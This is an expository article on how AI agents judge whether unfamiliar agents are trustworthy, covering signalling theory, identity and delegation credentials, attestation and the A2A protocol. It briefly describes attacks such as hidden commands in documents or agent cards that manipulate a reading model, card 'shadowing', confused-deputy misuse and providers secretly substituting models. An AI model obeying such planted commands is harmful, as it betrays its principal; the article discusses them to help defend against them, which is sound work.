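# How AI agents show other agents that they can be relied on, and how such signals fail

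## What it takes to rely on an unfamiliar agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running software tools or spending money. In practice it is usually a language model with instructions, some memory and a set of tools. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Several agents whose actions affect one another's results form a multi-agent system, which is heterogeneous when the agents come from different developers and answer to different principals. Agents in such a system often have not dealt with each other before, so each has to judge from what it can observe whether to deal with the other and on what terms.

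Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs a Korean supplier's contract translated by the next morning. It finds a translation agent that nobody at the company has dealt with, which offers to do the job but wants payment first. If the purchasing agent pays and the work is good, both principals gain. If it pays and gets nothing, or gets fluent text that misstates the penalty clause, the company loses the fee and perhaps much more.

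*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field for problems of this kind. It separates "vertical" problems, where an agent has to do what its own principal wants, from "horizontal" ones, where the preferences of several principals count. Solving the vertical problem doesn't solve the horizontal one. The purchasing agent should still worry about a translation agent that is perfectly loyal to a dishonest owner.

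Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list two sources of failure that are present in the translation deal. One is information asymmetry, because the translation agent knows how good its Korean is and the purchasing agent does not. The other is the difficulty of commitment, because nothing in the deal itself makes the translation agent do the work after it is paid. They also point out that bargaining failures come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not fix them.

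### Shared interests and mixed motives

Some of what the two agents have to settle involves no conflict. Suppose the contract can be sent in either of two file formats, and neither agent cares which as long as both use the same one. Each cell in the table lists the purchasing agent's payoff first and the translation agent's second.

| | Translation agent uses format A | Translation agent uses format B |
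|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent uses format A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Purchasing agent uses format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a pure coordination problem, and one message solves it. Either agent can announce a format and the other will follow, because neither has a reason to lie about the format or deviate from it.

To rely on each other, unfamiliar agents must be able to talk and must notice when they need to. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One learned to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to move left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting rules, so the figures don't show how often this would happen on a real road. They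 do show that two agents with the same aim can block each other because their habits differ.

The payment is another matter. Each side can keep its part of the bargain or cheat, and cheating pays.

| | Translation agent does good work | Translation agent returns junk |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Purchasing agent withholds payment** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets more by cheating, whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2) or cheats (1 instead of 0), so both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Having the purchasing agent pay first doesn't solve the problem. Once the translation agent has the money, it gets 3 if it doesn't work and only 2 if it does, so a purchasing agent that foresees this keeps its money.

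The interaction is mixed-motive because both parties prefer 2 each to 1 each but disagree about who should bear the risk of getting there. Most interactions are mixed-motive to some degree. Dafoe and colleagues examine the 144 distinct games possible when two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, and find some common interest in the vast majority.

The table assumes that both agents care only about the numbers in it, but many translation agents would not. The owner may want repeat business, or the developer may have built the agent to finish any job it takes money for. Paying such an agent first is sensible, but the purchasing agent cannot tell from outside whether it is dealing with one.

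### Known, readable, predictable, trusted, trustworthy

People use "trust" loosely for several different things, and an agent can have any one of them without the rest.

Recognisability is how well others can tell which agent they are dealing with, what kind of agent it is and who is responsible for it. A translation agent with a valid signature from a well-known firm is recognisable even if the firm released it this morning and nobody knows how it behaves. Legibility is how easily others can correctly infer an agent's goals or decision rule from what it shows. An anonymous agent that haggles over every cent makes it clear that it wants the largest fee, but others still can't tell whether it will pursue that fee by doing good work, padding the word count or selling the contract to a competitor.

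Predictability is how closely an agent's actions match what others expect, given what they know of it. An agent that has taken the fee and vanished forty times out of forty is about as predictable as an agent can be, even though its owner may be unknown and its purpose unclear. It is also reliably hostile, so nobody should pay it.

Trust is one agent's willingness to rely on another, and trustworthiness is whether the other deserves it. A purchasing agent that pays any translation agent that writes politely is very trusting, but its trust doesn't show whether the translation agents are trustworthy. A new translation agent may be honest and very good at Korean but still find no customers, because it has no evidence to show them. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this problem with the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, where the seller of a sound car would gladly reveal its condition,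 but the car goes unsold because the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it.

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, add that trust goes beyond reliance on regular behaviour. One can rely on a simple machine, but trust involves an assumption about the other's motives or integrity and carries the risk of betrayal. They also tie trust to a task, so an agent might deserve trust with a product manual but not with a contract. The purchasing agent can leave open whether a language model has motives in the full sense, but it needs to know whether the translation agent will do good work once paid. It has to judge this from signals, meaning anything it can observe about that agent and draw conclusions from.

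### Cheap talk

The easiest signal to send is a claim such as "I always deliver." Both an honest agent and a cheat would send it, because it takes no effort and the purchasing agent cannot check it. This kind of signal is called cheap talk.

Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium. The sender's words are unrelated to what it knows, the receiver ignores them, and neither can do better by changing only its own behavior. If the sender wants the receiver to say yes whatever the truth is, babbling is the only equilibrium. The translation agent is in this position because it wants the fee either way.

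Talk is more informative where interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In equilibrium the sender reveals only the range the quantity falls in, and the reports can carry more information when the preferences of the sender and receiver are closer.

One of Wolitzky's examples, adapted to the translation deal, shows why an agent might exaggerate. Suppose the translation agent has looked at the contract and knows its difficulty, which is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The purchasing agent wants to set a budget equal to the difficulty, but the translation agent always wants 3/16 more. If the difficulty is 0 and the purchasing agent believes exact reports, an honest report leaves the translation agent 3/16 short of the budget it wants, while a report of 1/4 gives it only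 1/16 too much. The translation agent therefore exaggerates, and the purchasing agent can no longer trust exact reports. A coarser report of "easy" (0 or 1/4) or "hard" (1/2 or 3/4) can still be credible if 1/4 is common enough compared with 0, and 3/4 compared with 1/2. Exact reports become credible again if the gap in preferences shrinks to 1/8 or less.

A sender that only wants the sale can still convey some information by comparing its own goods. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. By reporting only which good is better, the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A translation agent might therefore be believable when it ranks its Korean above its Japanese, even though "my Korean is excellent" carries no information. Wolitzky doubts how robust this is, because the seller gains equally from either message and any slight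 private preference between them could decide which one it sends.

### Signals that cost something, and evidence that cannot lie

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what can convey information when people have little incentive to report it honestly. In his example of hiring, an employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, but can see features the applicant cannot change, which Spence called indices, and features the applicant can change by spending money or effort, which he called signals. His main example of a signal is education. Nearly everything a software agent displays is a signal, since its operator can rewrite its name, manner and stated history in minutes.

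Spence's numerical example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everybody else. The less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, or *y\** > 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, or *y\** < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though education in this model makes nobody more productive. The sorting can be pure waste, since raising *y\** within that range costs the productive workers more without giving the employer any new information. The less productive workers are also worse off than they would be without signalling, when everyone would earn the average.

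The same condition applies to agents: a signal separates the trustworthy from the rest when sending it is worthwhile for a trustworthy agent but not for an untrustworthy one. In the payment table, an honest translation agent that wins the purchasing agent's reliance moves from 1 to 2, a gain of 1, while a cheat moves from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. The signal must therefore cost the honest agent less than 1 and the cheat more than 2. A flat registration fee cannot do this, however high, because it costs both the same. Everyone would pay a fee below 1, only cheats would pay one between 1 and 2, and nobody would pay one above 2.

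A deposit can do better. Suppose the translation agent lodges 2.5 with a third party, who gives it to the customer if the work is bad or never arrives. The deposit costs an honest agent almost nothing, but a cheat loses all 2.5. This works only if the third party can tell good work from bad, and Hu and Rong name reliable detection of misbehaviour as a requirement that all such schemes share. Spence also cautions that a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others. For example, an expensive qualification in legal Korean is evidence of skill but has little bearing on whether the agent will take the fee without doing the work.

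*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places verifiable evidence at the opposite extreme from cheap talk, with a continuum in between. A sender of cheap talk can lie without direct penalty, while a sender of verifiable information can withhold it but cannot falsify it. Withholding may not help the sender much, though. Suppose every translation agent holds a tamper-proof test score. If the best agent shows its score, customers infer that any silent agent is below the best, so the next best shows its score too, and this continues until only the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing. This reasoning holds only if customers know that every agent has a score and can show it easily. If some agents have no score, customers cannot tell an honest newcomer without one from an agent hiding a bad one.

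A signature on an agent's description of itself can prove who issued the description and that nobody has altered it since, but as Hu and Rong point out, the description may still be false.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information. A company that needs a confidential contract translated might value this greatly, since a human translator cannot forget the contract at will. The ability to make credible commitments can also support threats. For example, ransomware is more effective if the hacker can guarantee to restore the files after payment.

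### How sure is sure enough

Few real signals separate perfectly, so the purchasing agent ends up with a probability. Let *p* be the probability that the translation agent is trustworthy, *G* the gain from relying on it if it is, and *L* the loss from relying on it if it is not, both measured against walking away. The expected value of relying is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive when *p* exceeds the threshold

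*p\** = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With the payoffs in the payment table, and mutual cheating as the fallback, *G* and *L* are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a contract must be translated by morning, and a good translation is worth 2 while a bad one means a loss of 6, the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. The formula assumes a single encounter and a principal who cares only about the average result. A more cautious principal would want a higher threshold.

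Suppose that 60% of the translation agents on offer are trustworthy. Paying a random one has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so the purchasing agent should walk away. Now suppose that there is a signal which 90% of trustworthy agents send and 30% of untrustworthy ones send as well, and that this translation agent sends it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

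(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

That is above 0.75, and the expected value of paying is now about +0.55. If an agent does not send the signal, the probability drops to about 0.18.

The arithmetic is exact, but the inputs are usually guesses, so the purchasing agent should check how much they can change before its decision does. If the starting figure is 50% instead of 60%, the same signal raises the probability to exactly 0.75, where paying is no better than walking away. The assumption that 30% of untrustworthy agents send the signal may not hold either, because they have an incentive to imitate a signal that works. If more than 45% of them send it, the probability falls below the threshold and the purchasing agent should not pay.

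## Establishing which agent it is and who answers for it

A signal is useful to the purchasing agent only if it belongs to the agent asking for payment. A test score is little evidence of the translation agent's ability if that agent copied it from a competitor. The purchasing agent therefore has to establish which agent it is dealing with and which person or company is responsible for it.

Knowing who is responsible for an agent helps even when it doesn't show whether the agent is honest. Suppose in the urgent deal the company could sue a known operator and would recover half its loss on average. The loss falls from 6 to 3, and the threshold for paying falls from 0.75 to 3/(2 + 3), or 0.6. This assumes the operator has money and is in a country where a lawsuit is practical.

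### What an identity has to bind together

An agent has no body to which a document could tie its name, as a passport does for a person, and up to five organisations may have a part in making it what it is.

| Part of the identity | What the purchasing agent learns from it |
|---|---|
| Developer | Who built the agent and can repair or recall it |
| Model and version | Which test results apply to its Korean |
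| Instructions and tools | What it has orders to do, and whether it can send the contract elsewhere |
| Operator | Who runs it, stores the contract and can shut it down |
| Principal | Who gave it authority to take the job, and so who owes the translation |

The certificate behind the padlock in a browser binds a cryptographic key to a domain name. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the certificate doesn't show who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment.

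InterSAGE proposes an identity card that binds an agent to its developer, code package, operator and deployment context, with a separately verifiable signature for each. An intruder who took over the translation firm's servers could then misuse the firm's name, but could not pass off a different program as the developer's. The card does not identify the principal, whose authority is carried by a separate chain of delegation. The signature on the code package also wouldn't by itself cover a model running on another company's servers. Nor does it make the code safe. Zou and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26% of the agent skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities. The InterSAGE paper presents a design and leaves the detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers.

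In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a looser kind of ID, a container with a unique identifier and any attributes that might help others decide how to deal with the agent, such as test results, past incidents or the instructions it runs under. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up both that aircraft's maintenance history and facts about its type. An ID can also link an agent to other agents it has created. If someone tells one agent to run an influence campaign and it starts a thousand others, an investigator who catches one of them can trace the rest to their common source.

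Identifying an AI agent does not identify anyone who can be sued, because the agent is not a legal person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats "identity binding" as a separate task. This means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a registry links a car's licence plate to its driver. The responsible party may be someone other than the user, such as an employer or an insurer that has agreed to cover the agent's mistakes.

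### When it is still the same agent

Suppose the translation agent did good work for another company in March. Since then its operator has moved it to a newer model and rewritten its instructions, and the agent has added six months of jobs to its memory. Whether it is the same agent depends on why the purchasing agent is asking.

The agent is still the same one for liability, since the same firm answers for it. But any of the three changes could alter what it does, so it may not be the same agent for predicting the quality of the work. The March result is still evidence, but it is weaker.

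In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues attach each ID to an "instance", which is roughly one chat session with one user, and count even a regenerated response as a new instance. They do this because two sessions with the same model can behave differently if a user gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. This definition suits an investigator who wants to know which session went wrong, but is less useful to a customer, since an agent that becomes a new entity with every job never builds up a history. The simple version of the definition also leaves out memory that carries over between sessions.

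A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, shows whether the file has changed, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent will behave the same way. Correcting a comma in the agent's instructions changes their hash but probably not its behaviour. A customer's document containing hidden commands could enter the agent's memory and change its behaviour completely without changing the hash of its code.

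Copying has no close human parallel. An operator can run a thousand copies of the translation agent under one name, and one of them may have read something the others have not. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, set out to extend its framework of digital-identity risks to agents and concluded that agents needed a separate one (Biometric Update, *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*). One risk Kantara names is "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same.

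A workable rule is to keep one lasting identifier for whoever is responsible and to issue a new version number whenever the model, instructions or tools change. The purchasing agent can then decide how much of the old record still applies. The rule depends on the operator declaring its changes, and an operator that has switched to a cheaper model has a reason not to declare it.

### Checking a credential step by step

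The purchasing agent starts by asking for a credential, which is a statement about an agent, signed by an issuer whose signature others can verify. The translation agent sends one from its firm, containing an identifier, the firm's name, the model version, a public key, a limit on the jobs the agent may accept and an expiry time. This doesn't yet prove that the sender is the agent the credential describes, because anyone can copy a file.

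The purchasing agent then checks the signature. The issuer computes the signature from the credential and a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature was made from that credential, and the check fails if even one character has been altered. The purchasing agent must get the public key from somewhere other than the translation agent, which could otherwise invent an issuer and supply a key to match.

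The purchasing agent needs more than a valid signature. According to Chan and colleagues, a party can believe an ID only if it arrived unaltered, its claimed author wrote it, it belongs to the instance in question, and the party trusts the author. They add that even meeting all four conditions may not be enough. Cryptography can help with every condition except trust in the author, so the purchasing agent must now decide partly whether to believe the issuer rather than the translation agent. This is progress if the issuer is a well-known certifier, but not if it is an unknown firm.

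The credential may also be genuine but belong to somebody else. To check, the purchasing agent generates a long random number and asks the translation agent to sign it with the private key that matches the credential. Only a holder of that key can produce the signature, and because the number is new, a recording of an earlier answer won't work.

Many systems in use today skip this step. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that common access keys and "bearer" tokens do not prove identity. Anyone who gets hold of one can use it, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post recommends protocols that tie a token to a key and require whoever presents the token to prove they have that key.

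A cheat could still forward the random number to the honest agent, collect the signature and pass it back as its own. The signed message should therefore also include the purchasing agent's name and details of the connection, so that the signature can't be used in any other conversation. The purchasing agent then knows that it is talking to someone who controls the key, but not whether that person stole the key or how many copies of the agent share it.

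#### Following the authority back to a principal

The next question is whether the translation agent is allowed to make this deal. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a delegation credential to let third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the permissions it needs. The user issues the credential, which contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, and information about the user. The credential builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another or give an app access to their calendar.

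An agent's authority often comes through several grants. Suppose the translation firm's director authorises a coordinating agent to accept jobs of up to $1,000, and the coordinating agent authorises the translation agent to accept Korean contracts of up to $300. The purchasing agent checks that each grant has a valid signature, names the key that signs the next grant, and is no wider than the one before it. If the translation agent presents a limit of $2,000, the purchasing agent should reject it even if the coordinating agent's signature is genuine, because the coordinating agent could not grant more than its own $1,000 limit. InterSAGE builds the same rule into its credentials, so a later mistake in a company's settings cannot widen what the earlier signatures allowed.

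People who have no proper way to delegate access tend to share their own instead. In an example from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops open identity standards, Bob may read Alice's file but needs her permission to let Carol read it. If Alice is away, Bob will probably give Carol his password. NIST reports that giving personal and company passwords to agents has quickly become common. If Bob gives his password to an agent and the log shows that Bob opened the file, nobody can tell whether it was Bob or the agent.

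A valid chain of signatures also doesn't prevent the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks permission to do something gets an authorized agent to do it for them. The translation agent may have permission to read every client's contracts. If a new customer asks it to match the wording of "similar agreements", it might paste in a competitor's terms.

#### Scope, expiry and revocation

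The purchasing agent now compares the deal with the permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that run agents that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder may take. Permission to translate contracts, for example, doesn't obviously cover sending them to an outside proofreader. An agent's limitations matter as well. South and colleagues describe a text-only diagnostic agent that logs in to a clinic's records with a doctor's ordinary access. It cannot process a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end of its report. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the clinic's system could have sent the video to a human.

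A credential stops being valid when it expires or when its issuer revokes it, which means withdrawing it early. Suppose a thief copies the translation agent's key, and the firm notices at noon and immediately revokes the credential. If the purchasing agent downloads the list of revoked credentials every hour on the half hour, it will accept the thief until 12:30. If the firm issued credentials that last only 15 minutes, the thief would be locked out by 12:15 even if nobody checked a list. Neither measure helps before the firm notices the theft. Revoking a credential high up the chain also has to cancel everything below it, or the translation agent could go on accepting jobs after the director had withdrawn the coordinating agent's authority.

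The translation agent should run the same checks on the purchasing agent, which may have no authority to spend its company's money. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a claim, where an impostor on the hospital's side could submit fraudulent bills. Mutual authentication does not establish what either side intends, although South and colleagues write that it lets agents trust each other's intentions. The purchasing agent has learned that a real firm authorised the translation agent to take the job, but that firm could still intend to keep the fee and do nothing.

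### Finding out which software and model are running

None of these checks verifies the model version, so other agents have only the operator's claim about it. The operator may write "latest large model" in the credential but run a model at a tenth of the price.

Attestation, which is signed evidence of which software is running, can replace part of that claim with a measurement. Some processors can set aside a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read or alter in normal operation. When software loads into it, the processor hashes the software and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that its manufacturer built in. The purchasing agent sends a random number for the processor to include in the report, so that the operator can't reuse an old one. It checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hash with the one that the agent's developer has published.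 If the protected software also hashes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the report can cover the model too. The report should also contain a public key that the protected software has just created, because otherwise the operator could attest one machine and answer from another.

The purchasing agent then knows that a particular program is running on a particular kind of chip, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly broken protected memory of this kind, especially when they had physical access to the machine. A matching hash also doesn't show that the program is any good, or what it will do with instructions that arrive after it loads. Many agents will have no attestation to offer. NIST notes that many people expect cloud services to make better use of security hardware, but that agents on people's own computers will persist.

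Without attestation, one can only test the model from outside. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such tests work when a provider secretly replaces the model that customers pay for. It compares statistical tests on the model's answers, benchmark scores, and checks of log probabilities, which are the numbers a model assigns to each possible next word. The simulated cheats included running a compressed version of the model, sending a random share of requests to a substitute, and answering recognised benchmark questions with the real model. Tests that used only the text were clearly limited, especially against small changes and providers that adapted to the test. Log probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many providers don't reveal them. The paper also discusses protected hardware, which could provide proof but would slow the model somewhat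 and work only if providers adopted it.

Partial substitution is hard to catch because it shrinks the difference a tester has to measure. Suppose the real model answers a certain question with "blue" half the time and the substitute does so 40% of the time. After *n* answers, the random error in the measured share is about 0.5/√*n*, so 100 answers reduce it to 5 percentage points, which is low enough to begin to detect the 10-point gap. If the provider sends only one request in ten to the substitute, the gap shrinks to 1 point and the tester needs about 10,000 answers for the same confidence.

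The purchasing agent is in a worse position than the testers in that research. It sees finished translations rather than the model's direct answers, it may have no genuine copy of the model for comparison, and it needs one contract translated by morning. A developer or certifier could run such tests regularly and sign the results. For a single job, the agent would probably learn more by checking a few paragraphs of the translation.

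### Standards in progress

Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from February, mostly sought comments on what information an agent's identity needs, whether that identity should last or exist only for one task, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. It named existing standards as candidates, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running software. It limited the first phase to agents inside organisations and left out "external agents from untrusted sources", which is what the translation agent would be to the purchasing agent.

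The paper drew about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, and NIST decided to study consumer uses as well. In its August post, NIST concedes that consumer uses are harder. A business has little control over the agents its customers bring and may not be able to tell an agent from a human if the customer has shared a password.

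In October NIST followed with ten principles, in Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, and the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

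KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) is more relevant to the purchasing agent's problem. Despite its name, it is a specification for identity and delegation. The identity-verification company Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels. At the lowest level, agents use identifiers that organisations already have. The middle level adds signed delegation, revocation and decentralized identifiers, which a holder controls with a key instead of an account at a central provider. The highest level adds unalterable audit records and management of an identity over its whole life.

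The foundation's announcement promises verification between organisations without prior arrangements. This works for checking signatures, but the purchasing agent still needs a reason to trust whoever issued the credential. The evidence in the announcement is also thin. It describes early demonstrations in which agents made purchases for consumers, but includes no usage figures and no results from attempts to break the system.

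### Privacy and newcomers

Identification can reveal information that honest parties want to keep private. If the purchasing agent shows its company's name to every translation agent it approaches, a dozen strangers learn that the company is negotiating with a Korean supplier. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a data breach or legal investigation could expose IDs, and that a party that receives a user's identity can pass it on.

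Linking an agent to a legal identity doesn't require publishing that identity. Chan and colleagues' infrastructure paper suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a lawsuit. The agent would deal under a pseudonym. It could also prove that a registered company is responsible for it without revealing which one. But the intermediary would then be a tempting target for hackers and governments.

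Pseudonyms are weaker when no one answers for them. An operator that cheats under one can come back under another, or can run fifty that recommend each other. Identities that one party controls but passes off as independent are called Sybil identities. Limiting each verified person to one pseudonym would stop most of this, but every user would have to prove to someone that they are a real and distinct person. A deposit avoids that requirement and works even if nobody ever learns the operator's name, as long as someone can judge the work.

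Credential requirements can also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose a certifier charges $50,000 to audit a translation agent. A firm with a million jobs a year pays 5 cents per job, while one with a thousand pays $50, which may be more than the job earns. Customers may also accept credentials from only a few well-known issuers, since an ID is useful only to those who recognise it. Open standards such as KYA-OS lower the cost of having an identifier, but they can't give a newcomer an issuer that customers already trust.

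Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly for activities where an agent can do a lot of damage, such as making payments. They want services to stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how fast those agents can make requests. That seems right for most translation work, since a customer paying $5 for a menu translation doesn't need the legal name of whoever runs the agent. But open access gives newcomers only limited help, because the confidential contracts that call for identification are also likely to be the best-paid work.

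## Standard protocols for messages and self-description

Once the purchasing agent has identified the other agent, the two have to exchange an offer, a contract, a payment and a translation. A communication protocol is a set of rules that fixes the format of each message, the allowed order of messages, the states a job can be in and the errors an agent can report. Programs can then read each other's messages even if their developers have never met.

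A protocol can specify all of this and still leave the important questions open. If the translation agent lists "legal translation" among its skills, the purchasing agent can't tell from the format whether that includes a certified copy, whether the translation agent can do the work, or whether it intends to. In the 1990s, designers of agent languages tried to build meaning and sincerity into the messages themselves.

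### Messages defined by beliefs

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) grew out of a US defence research programme that began in the late 1980s. A KQML message includes a sender, a receiver, some content and a label for what the sender is doing, such as "tell" for stating a fact. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later drafted its own standard, FIPA-ACL, based largely on Arcol, a language from France Télécom.

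These languages defined messages by the sender's state of mind. In Arcol, an agent may "inform" another of a claim only if it believes the claim, thinks the other doesn't believe it yet, and intends the other to believe it. These conditions suit a helpful assistant with a single user but not a negotiation. Suppose the two agents have settled on $200 and the purchasing agent writes "So the price is $200" to close the deal. Strictly speaking, Arcol forbids that "inform" because the translation agent already believes the price is $200. FIPA relaxed some of these conditions but kept the general approach.

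Singh (1999) objected that definitions of this kind don't suit most multi-agent systems, because nobody can determine beliefs and intentions uniformly across agents built by different people. If a customer accused the translation agent of sending an insincere "inform", an investigator would have to find the relevant belief inside the program. One agent might keep its beliefs in a database, while another might be a neural network with no such entry to look up. If nobody can test whether an agent complies with the standard, its developer can claim that it does whether or not this is true.

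### Messages defined by commitments

Singh's alternative was to define a message by the social commitments it creates, meaning who owes what to whom. A common notation is C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition holds. The translation agent's offer would be

C(translation agent, purchasing agent, $200 paid by 6 p.m., translation delivered by 8 a.m.).

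The deal then changes what each side owes.

| Event | The translation agent owes | The purchasing agent owes |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Delivery by 8 a.m., if paid by 6 p.m. | Nothing |
| Acceptance | Delivery by 8 a.m., if paid by 6 p.m. | $200 by 6 p.m. |
| Payment | Delivery by 8 a.m. | Nothing |
| Delivery | Nothing | Nothing |

If the translation agent is paid and then fails to deliver by 8 a.m., it is in breach. Anyone with the messages, the payment record and a clock can work this out without knowing what either agent believed. The translation agent owes the translation even if it never meant to deliver it, just as a winning bidder at an auction owes the price whatever they intended. Singh set out these definitions in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what is true at which time, which suits deadlines.

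A commitment is only as easy to check as its terms. If the translation agent sends fluent nonsense at 7 a.m., the log records only that a file arrived on time, and someone who reads Korean has to establish the breach. Even after the breach is proven, recovering the $200 takes a deposit, a court or a reputation the firm doesn't want to lose.

In the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018), Singh also argues against giving all applications one fixed list of message types. The broad standard meanings rarely fit, so developers add undocumented meanings of their own. This happened with KQML, whose users developed so many dialects that agents from different projects couldn't understand each other. Some agents used variants of "tell" for almost everything. Singh proposes that each application define its own messages in terms of commitments. A translation market, for example, could define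 "accept quote" as the message that creates the $200 debt in the table.

### From agent card to finished task

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, makes no use of agents' beliefs. One of the guiding principles in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is "opaque execution", which means that agents work together using declared capabilities and exchanged information, without revealing their plans, memory or tools. This lets competitors' agents work together, but it also means that the purchasing agent sees only what the translation agent chooses to declare.

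The exchange starts with discovery. If the purchasing agent knows the translation firm's domain, it requests a file called agent-card.json from a standard location there. In this machine-readable file, known as an agent card, the firm's agent states its identity, skills and address. According to the A2A Project's *Agent discovery*, a client agent uses the card to decide whether the other agent suits the task, how to structure a request and how to connect securely.

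specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which include a name, a description, a version, at least one interface and the agent's skills. The provider's name, the login methods and signatures are optional. A short card for the translation agent might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | What the purchasing agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "LexKo: fast, accurate legal translation" | Nothing, since the firm wrote both |
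| Version | 3.2 | Nothing, since the firm picks the number |
| Interface | An address on the firm's domain, using A2A 1.0 | Whether an agent answers there in that format |
| Capabilities | Live progress updates | Whether updates arrive |
| Input and output | PDF in, Word out | Whether it accepts and returns such files |
| Skill | "Korean contracts", tagged "legal" and "certified" | Only a claim, though a sample paragraph would give some evidence |
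| Provider | The firm's name | Only a claim until a credential backs it up |
| Login method | OAuth 2.0 | Whether the login works |
| Signature | Made with the firm's key | Whether anyone has altered the card since |

The purchasing agent can check most of the entries about the connection, but the entries that bear on whether to pay $200 are only claims. They also take little effort to make. Microsoft (2026) advertises that developers using its agent framework can make an existing agent available through A2A with a few lines of code. By Spence's test, having a card therefore can't separate honest agents from cheats, because both can get one with almost no effort.

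#### What signing the card adds

Two copies of a card can have the same content but different hashes because their spacing or field order differs. Under the protocol described in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the firm therefore puts the card into a standard form before signing it, then attaches the signature and a pointer to the public key. The purchasing agent puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature against that key.

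An agent's card describes the agent and gives the address where it receives jobs. Signing the card protects against "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address so that the jobs go to the attacker. The protection fails if the agent sending the jobs accepts an unsigned card or checks the signature with a key that the attacker supplied.

As Ghumare rightly notes, signing an A2A card secures its integrity but not identity, although the organisations behind A2A promote signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". The client must still decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. A signature also doesn't help if that organisation has hidden commands in its own description to manipulate the model that reads it. Ghumare therefore advises treating every card as untrusted input.

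#### The task and its result

The purchasing agent now logs in using one of the methods listed on the card and sends a message with the contract attached. The translation agent can answer a simple question directly, but for longer work it opens a task with its own identifier. The task moves through states such as "submitted" and "working" and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The finished translation is an "artifact" in A2A terminology.

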